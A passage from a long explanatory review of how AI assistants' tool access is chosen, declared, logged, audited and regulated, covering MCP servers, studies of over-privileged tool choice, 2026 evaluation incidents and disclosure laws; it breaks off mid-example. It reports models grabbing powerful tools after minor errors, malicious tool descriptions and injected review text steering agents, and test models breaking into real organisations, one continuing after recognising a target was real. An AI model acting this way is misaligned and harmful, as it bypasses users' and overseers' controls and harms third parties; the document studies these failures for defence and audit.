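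Failed calls seem to make models much more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These counts don't show what it would have done without the errors. A later study by other researchers, described below, tested two Qwen models with and without errors. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With errors, they did so prematurely in 56.6% and 63.4%, respectively.

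#### What prompting and training changed

Yang and colleagues first tried existing safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a Mistral model, that rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Enrolling a student is not a harmful request, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to handle that task differently.

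The next experiment added an instruction to the system prompt to prefer the tool with the least access and to retry after an error. This made assistants less likely to choose tools with more access than they needed, but the effect weakened as failures added up.

Training for this specific behaviour helped more. The researchers first showed three small Qwen models examples of good choices, then rewarded them in simulated tasks. Before small adjustments for length, a model gained 1 point for finishing with only ordinary tools and lost 1 for using a powerful tool too early. If it had tried every ordinary tool first, it still gained 0.3 for using a powerful one. After training, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on three tests of general ability.

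The training tasks were new, but they followed the same pattern as the test, with one error and then success, so the models may have partly learned that a second attempt always works. Real services can stay down for hours, and a model that keeps retrying during an outage like that isn't very useful.

### Does it help to label each tool's privilege?

A model may also choose badly because nobody has told it how much access each tool has. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They tested eight models under five conditions: no addition, a privilege label at the end of each tool's description (such as "[Privilege: administer, cost 9/10]"), an instruction to use the least access, both the label and the instruction, and an irrelevant label giving a typical response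 time.

They also counted how often the model finished the task without using any powerful tool. The table shows results for six of the models, as percentages of scenarios:

| Model | Too early: nothing added | Too early: labels | Too early: both | Finished safely: nothing added | Finished safely: labels | Finished safely: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
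| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Labels alone barely change the share of tasks that most models finish safely, despite the impressive results in the first three columns. Qwen3.5-397B's attempts to publish an article show why. With nothing added, it got an error from one ordinary tool and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then used the same powerful tool. The June measure doesn't count that second run as over-privileged, although a retry would have worked. With both additions, the model retried the first tool and succeeded.

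The labels work because of their content. The response times never reduced premature use of powerful tools, and for DeepSeek they increased it by 12.1 percentage points. In a test of two Qwen models on a sample of 100 scenarios, the labels kept most of their effect when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. MCP tool annotations could carry similar information, but Parkinson and colleagues found no study of whether agents use them. Like annotations, the labels would need to come from a trusted source.

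GPT-5.2 and Claude both finished more scenarios safely with the instruction alone (68.9% and 30.0%) than with the instruction and labels together. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. The study counts this as an unfinished task, but many people would prefer it to an assistant that overrides their company's approval process because of a brief server outage.

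The two studies' rates also differed for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the first study and 12.9% in the second. In the second, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The studies used different settings and ran the model differently, so a rate from this benchmark may not apply to a product built on the same model. An auditor can cheaply repeat the test with the product's own prompt. The second study's 13,600 runs on hosted models cost about $118.

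### Approval prompts and administrator controls

If neither the rules nor the model can be relied on to choose correctly, the product can ask the user. Claude, for example, asks once before an artifact uses a connected service. Claude Code has permission rules for individual tools, and its automatic mode leaves most decisions to a classifier.

There is little evidence about how people respond to permission prompts. In their paper on the elastic model, Parkinson and colleagues expect people to approve broad access just to get on with their work, and cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. Their explanation is plausible, but the figure doesn't prove it, because 93% of the requests may have been fine and users may have carefully refused the rest. To find out, someone would have to mix in requests that users should refuse and count how many they refuse.

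A prompt that says only "Allow `send_email`?" doesn't let Ana distinguish the lunch email from a leak. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the action, the recipient, the kinds of data involved and the sources that led to the request. The user could then approve it once, change an argument, narrow the access or refuse. They would reserve such prompts for messages to outsiders, payments, deletions, software releases and changes to permissions. Nobody yet knows how often an assistant should ask. People stop reading prompts when there are too many, but with too few, the assistant may take an irreversible step before asking.

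Administrators usually control access through accounts and roles. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building assistants, each agent runs under a role, and Amazon's software checks every call against the role's permissions. This reliably blocks actions the administrator ruled out. But the role identifies only the agent, so the same permissions apply whoever made the request. If one agent calls another, the second has all the access its role allows, even if the user's task needs much less.

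Administrators also have to guess which tasks will come up. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a programmer who connects an assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them on every repository the programmer can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A newer kind of token could limit the assistant to reading that repository, but the programmer's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

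The 2026-07-28 version of the Model Context Protocol partly addresses excess access by letting a client start with narrow access. If a call needs more, the server returns an error that lets the client request it. This gives administrators a reason to grant little access at first. But the process doesn't show the server whether the extra access is for Ana's task or for an instruction hidden in an email.

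Excess access was common before AI assistants. The same paper cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. An assistant that inherits such a cloud account can use the 99% of permissions that previously went unused.

### What a call log must record

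Checks and prompts will sometimes let the wrong call through, and someone will want to know who authorised it. A useful log entry for Ana's email might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-24T10:42:07Z",
  "request": "Email Ben the time and place of Friday's lunch",
  "acting_for": ["ana", "example-company", "assistant-7"],
  "permitted": "read Friday's events; send one email to Ben",
  "valid_until": "task complete",
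  "tool": "send_email",
  "definition_hash": "9f2c41d0",
  "arguments": { "to": "ben@example.com", "body": "[withheld]" },
  "influenced_by": ["Ana's request", "calendar event evt_611"],
  "decision": "allowed: Ana named this recipient",
  "result": "sent as msg_204",
  "previous_entry": "41ab7e93"
}
```

Most of these fields follow the list in Surapani and colleagues. An ordinary server log might contain only the time, the tool, the account and the result, which would show that the assistant sent an email but not whether Ana had asked for it. `acting_for` identifies the chain of principals, and `influenced_by` would show whether a stranger's text prompted the call. The log should also record refused calls and any approval a user gave. The hash identifies the tool definition in force at the time, which matters if the server has changed it since.

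The `previous_entry` field is a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so a reader can tell that the log has changed. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the log, because an attacker who controls the agent could then erase the evidence.

Many organisations fall far short of this standard. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, cited in the same review, only 28% could trace agents' actions back to a responsible person across all their systems. Tracing is harder when a call passes through several companies that each keep their own log in their own format.

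Even a perfect log can't establish what a person meant. A digital signature can show that somebody with Ana's key approved "sort out Friday's lunch", but not that she expected this to include an email to Ben, because the model added that step. For important actions, the log needs to include Ana's approval of the specific message.

The fields that make a log useful also make it sensitive, because a complete log may contain users' requests, the model's reasoning and all the personal data the tools returned. If Ana's host logs the calendar's full reply in step 4, the log will include her visit to the cancer clinic, even though the model never saw it. That record may remain after she deletes the appointment, and anyone who investigates the lunch email could read it.

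Companies can encrypt the most sensitive fields, restrict who reads them and delete entries after a fixed period. They can also store a hash of the message instead of its text. An investigator who got a copy of the message from Ben could then check that it was genuine, but couldn't recover a message that everyone had deleted. A hash protects short, predictable values less well, because someone can keep hashing likely values until one matches.

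Another option that Surapani and colleagues mention is to record risky actions in full and only summarise the rest. This saves space and exposes less personal data, but the log could omit the cause of a leak. In the restaurant example, sending the message is the risky action, but the malicious instruction came from a review that the assistant had only read. A summary such as "read 12 reviews" wouldn't show which review contained it. Keeping the full text of public pages would solve that problem with little effect on Ana's privacy. For her calendar, the log could keep only the identifiers of the events the assistant used.

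## How far can actual access differ from declared access?

The host that sends Ana's lunch email can check Ben's address and log the result, but it can't monitor what the code behind `send_email` does with the message. That code might also save a copy or pass Ben's address to a marketing service. The tool definition wouldn't show this, and MCP has no mechanism for comparing a definition with the code.

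### Tools that do more or less than they claim

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the example of a weather tool whose description mentions only weather. Its code also saves the city in the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may only have wanted to improve recommendations, but neither the user nor the model can learn about the saved history from the tool's definition.

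Let *F* be the functions that a tool's definition claims and *F*′ those that its code carries out. Let *E* be the effects on its surroundings that the definition discloses and *E*′ the effects the code really has. The researchers call a tool inconsistent if

*F* ≠ *F*′ or *E*′ ⊈ *E*

A tool's functions have to match its definition exactly, but its effects only have to stay within what the definition discloses. A tool therefore passes the test for effects even if its definition discloses an effect it never has.

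To apply this to real software, they built a program that extracts each tool's definition and code, including helper functions up to three calls deep. They then ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the definition and the code are consistent and, in a second prompt, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, they use a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each.

The program extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. The program flagged 1,907 of the rest, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those with a description. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool, and 183 servers, each with three or more, accounted for 60% of the cases. An auditor who finds one false description on a server therefore has a good reason to read the others.

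The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent and five of the unflagged ones were inconsistent, so the program found 97% of the inconsistent tools in this sample. That figure is too high for the full dataset, where unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If the same error rates hold there, the program correctly flagged about 1,830 tools and missed about 380. It would then have found 83% of the inconsistent tools, and about 13% of tools with a description would be inconsistent. These estimates rest on only five missed tools, so they could be off by several points.

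The most common type of mismatch, at 35% of cases, was a description that included something the code didn't do. Undeclared side effects made up 25% of cases, or about 2.5% of all the tools in the study. However, a false claim in a description can be as dangerous as an undeclared side effect. One trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. A PDF converter was described as working locally, but it uploaded files to an outside service. An auditor who relied on either description would have recorded a safeguard that didn't exist.

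An earlier study, *Don’t believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), would have missed the trading tool because it ignored functions that a developer claims but never builds. It compared the code of 10,240 servers with the files that describe each project, such as its README, using a language model to list the functions in each. In 1,393 servers, or about 14%, the documentation covered less than 80% of the functions in the code.

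That figure counts servers and the 9.93% counts tools, so the two aren't directly comparable. They also measure slightly different things, because a function missing from the README may still have its own tool definition. In one case, a trading server's documentation omitted the functions for submitting and cancelling orders. If the server publishes these functions as tools, any client that requests its tool list will find them, so the model would have information that someone who read only the README would lack. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the earlier method and ran it on their 197 confirmed mismatches, it found 90. Part of that shortfall comes from the narrower definition, and part may come from differences between the rebuilt version and the original.

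A third study, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), assessed 10,831 servers and found 3,449 cases in which a parameter's description didn't match the schema or the code. Such an error can be harmful even when the tool as a whole does what it claims. If a field named `minutes` really takes hours, Ana's 30-minute lunch will block 30 hours in her calendar.

There is only weak evidence that popular servers have more honest documentation. Li, Ma and colleagues found severe mismatches in 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars and in none with 10,000 or more. But the top group had only 19 servers, so even at the same 3.5% rate there would be about an even chance of finding none. The share of servers with fully matching documentation fell with popularity, from 53% in the lowest group to 29% among those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars, possibly because popular servers have more functions to document.

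A well-formed tool definition also isn't necessarily accurate. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 randomly chosen servers and found no fatal schema errors, so a check for valid schemas would have passed every tool. Tool annotations add little information about what tools actually do. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined the annotations on 98,291 tools and found that 3.1% were annotated as destructive. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so the study doesn't show how many of the others are destructive.

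Differences between declared and actual access matter more because many MCP servers run without a sandbox that would stop an undeclared action. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that broad access to the host computer is common.

### Descriptions that steer the model

A tool's description can match its code and still mislead the model. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) offered models two identical tools, but one description also praised its tool and urged the model to use it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the promoted tool more than seven times as often as the plain one. The paper also tested other edits, using ten models in total, and every edit it evaluated gave the tool an advantage over the same tool with its original description.

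If two companies offer Ana's assistant equivalent calendar tools, the wording of the tools' descriptions could decide which company receives her appointments, even though neither description misstates what its tool does. Comparing the descriptions with the code wouldn't reveal the problem.

A description can also affect how a model uses other tools. In *MCPXKIT*'s tests (2025), malicious descriptions that altered the use of harmless tools and descriptions that presented a tool as the best option each succeeded more than 70% of the time. An auditor who reviews one server's tools in isolation can miss this, because the harm appears only when another server's tools are in the same prompt.

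One defence is to rewrite the descriptions before the model chooses a tool. *ToolTweak* (2025) had the model itself rephrase every description in neutral language. This reduced the promoted tool's share of calls to near the 20% expected by chance when its description used simple boasts. It also reduced the effect of the paper's more elaborate descriptions on every model tested, but those kept much more of their advantage. The defence left the tools' names unchanged, and a name can influence the choice too. A model that removes sales talk might also remove a useful instruction, such as the calendar tool's rule about adding events only when the user asks.

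An auditor who has the tool definitions and access to the model, but no code, can measure how much a description steers the model toward a tool. They can offer the model two copies of the tool, one with the original description and one with a neutral version, and count how often it calls each over many ordinary requests. They should also swap the order of the tools, in case the model tends to call whichever comes first. The result may not hold for another model or another mix of tools.

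### Test environments with an open connection

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that test environments had given their models access that the companies believed was closed. The models were unreleased or specially configured, and consumer assistants weren't involved. Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can attack computer systems, normally in a simulated network with invented targets.

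Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, although the machines it was using were connected. Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, apparently treating them for most of the time as part of the exercise. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

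Other companies had similar incidents during Irregular's tests. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for incidents involving its own models. Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to a press report quoted by Willison.

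Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the company unintentionally left internet access available. Part of the problem was an invented company name that turned out to match a real web domain. The post traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same underlying issue, so adding up the companies' figures may count some events or victims twice. The Record noted that the post didn't give the total number of incidents.

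These cases differ from a model breaking out of a sandbox, though the two are easily confused. In a statement quoted by Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape". Anthropic contrasts its incidents, in which the path was already open, with OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken out of an isolated environment. Preventing such an escape requires testing how strong the boundary is, whereas in the Irregular cases it would have helped just to check that a boundary existed. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August that fits neither description. The testers had deliberately given Claude internet access, and it took unauthorised actions, so checking the network would have revealed nothing wrong.

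#### How the false statement affected Claude

The prompt's claim about internet access misled the people running the test and also Claude, which Anthropic says took real systems to be part of the simulation as a result. The three models involved responded differently when they saw signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered that the system might be real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was simulated. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated incidents.

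In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as both. It identified motivated reasoning in the models and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Closing the connection would therefore have prevented the harm in these cases without correcting the models' behaviour.

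#### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and later resumed them with new rules, which it also asks outside testers to follow. Under these rules, someone must verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation. A monitor must watch the model's actions and network activity, and end the run if the model goes beyond the permitted scope. In Anthropic's own evaluations, an automated classifier can also block a suspicious tool call before it runs.

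Prompts must now state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model grounds to dismiss what it sees.

Irregular disabled the evaluation and expanded its manual review of what models do. It plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers. It also intends to recheck invented names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time.

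The errors extended beyond one supplier. Anthropic searched the records of its own recent internal evaluations and found further sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

#### What carries over to consumer assistants

We can infer almost nothing about Ana's assistant from how often these incidents occurred. The models in Anthropic's tests were told to break into something, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Its new rules for testers don't apply to customers who use models with the safeguards in place.

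A declaration of access is weak evidence outside the tests too. An assistant's prompt may say that its code container has no network access, but an outsider who recovers that prompt has the same evidence that Claude had in the tests. The people who wrote the statement may also believe it. In the Irregular cases, computer security specialists at two companies did not notice for about three months that a statement about their own test environment was false.

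### How to check a declaration

Different checks answer different questions, and each requires access that an outsider may not have:

| Check | Access it requires | What it can reveal | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | The source code, including helper functions and libraries | Undeclared effects and missing safeguards | Whether the running server uses this code, and with which settings |
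| Test calls with observed effects | An account, and a way to see the effect outside the conversation | What the tool did in those calls | Behaviour under rare conditions, and effects inside the provider's systems |
| Network measurement from inside the sandbox | Permission to run code there | Connections that are open at that moment | Untested routes, later changes, and what permitted hosts do with the data |
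| Comparing logs with declarations | Complete transcripts and network logs, usually from the operator | Access that the assistant used | Open access that it never used, and anything the logs leave out |

#### Reading the code

Automated scanners must identify where outside input enters a program, and *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains why they often fail to do so in MCP servers. Developers register tools in many different ways, but scanners tend to recognise only the simplest. A clean report may therefore mean that the scanner never reached the code behind the tool.

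A language model can handle more styles, but its accuracy depends on how the question is worded. When Shi and colleagues asked only whether a definition and its code were consistent, the model found 47% of the mismatches among their 400 real examples. When they asked only whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. An auditor who asks only one question could therefore miss many mismatches or report many false ones. Shi and colleagues' program avoids most errors of both kinds by combining the two questions.

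Even a perfect reading of source code covers only the code the auditor has. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that source code can't show how a particular deployment is configured or whether it enforces access control while running. According to *MCP-38* (2026), MCP gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool's code hasn't changed since they approved it, and a server can load new code as it runs. An auditor of a remote server therefore needs evidence from the operator of which version is in use, because a matching schema doesn't establish that.

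#### Test calls

Test calls show what a running server does, including differences between servers that can't be seen in the official format they share. *MCPGuard* (2026) sent invalid values to 32 public MCP servers, from providers that included Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted malformed web addresses in the information that client and server exchange when they connect. *MCPGuard* also requested a resource, such as a file, using a malformed identifier. Of the 21 servers that supported such requests, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked for the resource and reported that they couldn't find it, and one accepted the request.

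The main weakness of test calls is that a tool may misbehave only occasionally. If a tool does something undeclared in a share *p* of calls, independently each time, the chance that *n* test calls all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, an auditor who makes 50 calls has a 61% chance of missing the behaviour. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 calls. If the behaviour depends on a date or a particular customer, repeating the same call won't help. The auditor also has to see the effect. The weather tool that saves Ana's searches would return the same forecast as one that doesn't save them, so only someone with access to its database or code could tell the difference.

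#### Network measurement

Testing the network would have been the most direct way to find the open connections at Irregular. Before any model started work, a short program inside the environment could have tried to contact a server that the testers controlled. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every path to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Under its new rules, testers also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox. A person must supervise this closely, preferably with the whole sandbox inside a second one, and the model must stop and report if it finds a way out.

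A failed connection shows little about routes that nobody tried, as with Pluto Security's five attempts to send data out of a Claude artifact. A successful connection may be one that the operator allowed on purpose. In a consumer assistant, users can often run a program in the code container to test connections, but they can't run it on the provider's own servers, where tools such as web search may operate.

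#### Comparing logs with declarations

Anthropic found its incidents by searching the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Only six runs were involved, so someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished.

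Searching every transcript automatically is also hard. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs are full of simulated attacks that look suspicious by design. A network log is easier to compare with a declaration. If the declaration allows connections only to the model's API, any other outside connection in the log contradicts it, regardless of the model's reasoning.

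A log can't show an open connection that no model has used. Someone who had checked only the logs in March, before the first known incident, might have concluded that the environments were offline. Organisations whose systems are accessed may not notice the intrusion either. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had detected it.

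## What must developers disclose about tools, and who may inspect them?

Anthropic could trace its incidents to six of 141,006 runs because it had the records of all of them. Nobody outside the company could have done the same search. A law could give outsiders a right to such records, or at least to a list of tools, but most AI laws regulate models, which are only one part of an assistant.

The table compares six sets of rules. None of them requires a developer to publish its tool definitions.

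| Rule | What it covers about tools | Sandboxes and storage | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | How the model can interact with outside software | Not named | Companies that build products on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Access to tools; the system prompt | Not named as sources of risk | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | 2 August 2025, with the Act |
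| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | How the system interacts with outside software | Only through architecture and cybersecurity | Authorities and the bodies that assess the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Not named | Not named | The public, with redactions | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Follows California's model | Follows California's model | The public | 1 January 2027 |
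| Illinois, SB 315 | Follows California's model, plus an audit | Follows California's model | The public, the state and an independent auditor | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

### How EU rules for models reach tools

The AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to document it for companies that build on it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the documentation must cover, including how the model can interact with outside software and what those companies need to integrate it. This clearly includes function calling, so a shop that builds a customer-service bot on a rented model is entitled to learn how tool calls work. The annex gives the shop's customers no right to learn which tools the bot has.

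The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. It applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose harmful effects could spread across the EU. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The chapter covers models rather than whole AI systems, but signatories must also consider the software that others can be expected to build the model into.

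The Code treats the ability to use tools as a capability and access to them as an affordance, much as Sharkey and colleagues do. Tool access comes first in the Code's list of affordances and other sources of risk, which also includes the level of human oversight and the number of users. The list omits persistent storage and sandboxes, but it is explicitly not exhaustive.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. It describes the model's affordances at a high level, the available versions and the system prompt. The Code counts versions with access to different tools as different versions of a model, so a signatory that offers a version with a shell and another without should describe both.

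Whether the report must include the tool definitions depends on what counts as the system prompt. The Code defines it as the instructions, guidelines and contextual information that a model receives before a user interaction begins. Tool definitions usually reach the model as text at that point, so they seem to qualify. A developer could argue that the term covers only the core instructions, which are all that Anthropic publishes in its archive. Even the broader reading would exclude deferred tools and any MCP server that a user adds later.

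GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests that the AI Office could compare the report with the company's advertising to find intended behaviours that the developer left out. This would also work for tools. If a company advertises an assistant that manages calendars, its report should mention calendar access.

#### When a new tool requires a new report

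The Code gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can require an updated Model Report, but only if the change materially undermines the developer's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. A shell with an open network connection might do that, while a tool for reading restaurant reviews presumably wouldn't. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides that no update is needed, the AI Office may not hear about the tool for months.

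If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

Signatories send their reports to the AI Office without redactions, except those that national security law requires. They publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. Ana may not learn from these summaries whether her assistant keeps a copy of her calendar.

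The AI Office may learn more about a tool from the reports filed after it causes harm than from the original Model Report. A signatory that learns of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to report the chain of events. The final report must also analyse the cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover the whole product. An assistant that employers use to screen job applicants would fall under them, but one Ana uses to arrange lunch normally would not. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what providers must document, including how the system interacts with outside software, the versions of relevant software, how the components work together, the cybersecurity measures and the changes made over the system's life.

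The annex doesn't require developers to disclose a tool's name, description or schema. It would be hard to describe an assistant's architecture honestly without mentioning its tools, but a developer could write only "connects to external calendar services". The annex's line on third-party tools covers only those used to develop the system, so it probably doesn't apply to an MCP server that the finished product calls. The annex also has no entry for how long the system keeps users' data, which EU privacy law regulates separately.

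These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them. The reasons it gives include late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that assess products. *The National Law Review* reported in July that the rules would now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

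### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most advanced AI models. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), reporting lets the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. The law therefore has little bearing on a calendar tool that copies appointments without the user's knowledge.

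According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, with details such as its intended uses and modalities (text, images and so on). Large developers also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but they can redact trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity or national security. Tools matter here only if they contribute to such a risk. A tool that let a model operate laboratory equipment might belong in the risk assessment, but one sentence about it could be enough.

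New York and Illinois use the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois law requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). Giving an existing model a new tool seems unlikely to trigger this requirement, because it changes the product but not the model. The EU's Code is clearer on this point because it names additional tools.

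Illinois adds an independent annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws that rely on documents developers write themselves. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. When Illinois passed the law in July 2026, neither California nor New York had an equivalent. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues also regard the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states.

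The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. This could seriously limit audits of tools. The auditor can ask for evidence if the developer promises in its framework that models will never run code outside a sandbox, but there may be nothing to check if the framework doesn't mention sandboxes. Carahsoft adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state.

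Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. They are a far smaller share for the largest developers, who may worry more about the published audit than the fine.

### Official guidance on agents

Government guidance deals with tools and permissions more directly than these laws, but few companies have to follow it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. It calls for least privilege, an inventory of system components, and audit records that give each event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and who or what was involved.

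NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems in general. In August 2025, it proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and log their actions. The existing controls can be read in different ways, so an inventory might list a calendar server as one component without listing its 12 tools, and an audit record might name the assistant's account without naming Ana.

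Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs, to link each agent's identity to a responsible person or department, and to decide in advance which actions need human approval. It also advises telling users what actions an agent can take and which of their data it can reach. This last recommendation is closer to what Ana needs than anything in the six laws and codes above. The 13 capabilities in the framework from Singapore's GovTech could help an organisation write such a notice without listing every tool.

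### What app directories require

OpenAI and Anthropic require outside developers to disclose more about their tools than any of these laws requires of the two companies. Both companies run directories of apps or connectors and review submissions before listing them. As of early 2026, OpenAI's guidelines required developers to label each tool correctly as read-only or not, destructive or not, and open-world or not. Anthropic's policy required the applicable MCP annotations, particularly the read-only and destructive labels, along with descriptions that match what each tool does.

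These rules provide some basis for relying on a tool's annotations, because a developer who mislabels a deletion tool as read-only risks rejection or removal from the directory. A client has no such basis when the server comes from an unknown developer.

However, the code behind a remote server can change after approval, even if the reviewed tool definition stays fixed, as it does at OpenAI. To detect such a change, the directory's reviewers would need the source code and some proof that the server is running it. Users can also bypass the directory by connecting a custom MCP server.

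The directory rules don't apply to the companies' own built-in tools. Anthropic asks the developer of a listed calendar connector for a precise description, yet its public archive omits the definition of `bash_tool`. Users can reasonably trust Anthropic more than an unknown developer, and those who do have less need for an outside review, but they would still benefit from the description.

### Could a bill of materials list tools?

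A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search these lists for products that contain the library. The US government set out minimum fields in 2021, including each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies.

An ordinary bill would show that a product includes version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, but not that this version lets the model choose a shell. Some formats can hold more. CycloneDX, which the OWASP Foundation maintains, has entries for outside services as well as for machine-learning models. An entry for a made-up calendar server might look like this:

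```json
{
  "name": "calendar-server",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "authenticated": true,
  "x-trust-boundary": true,
  "data": [
    { "flow": "bi-directional", "classification": "personal" }
  ],
  "properties": [
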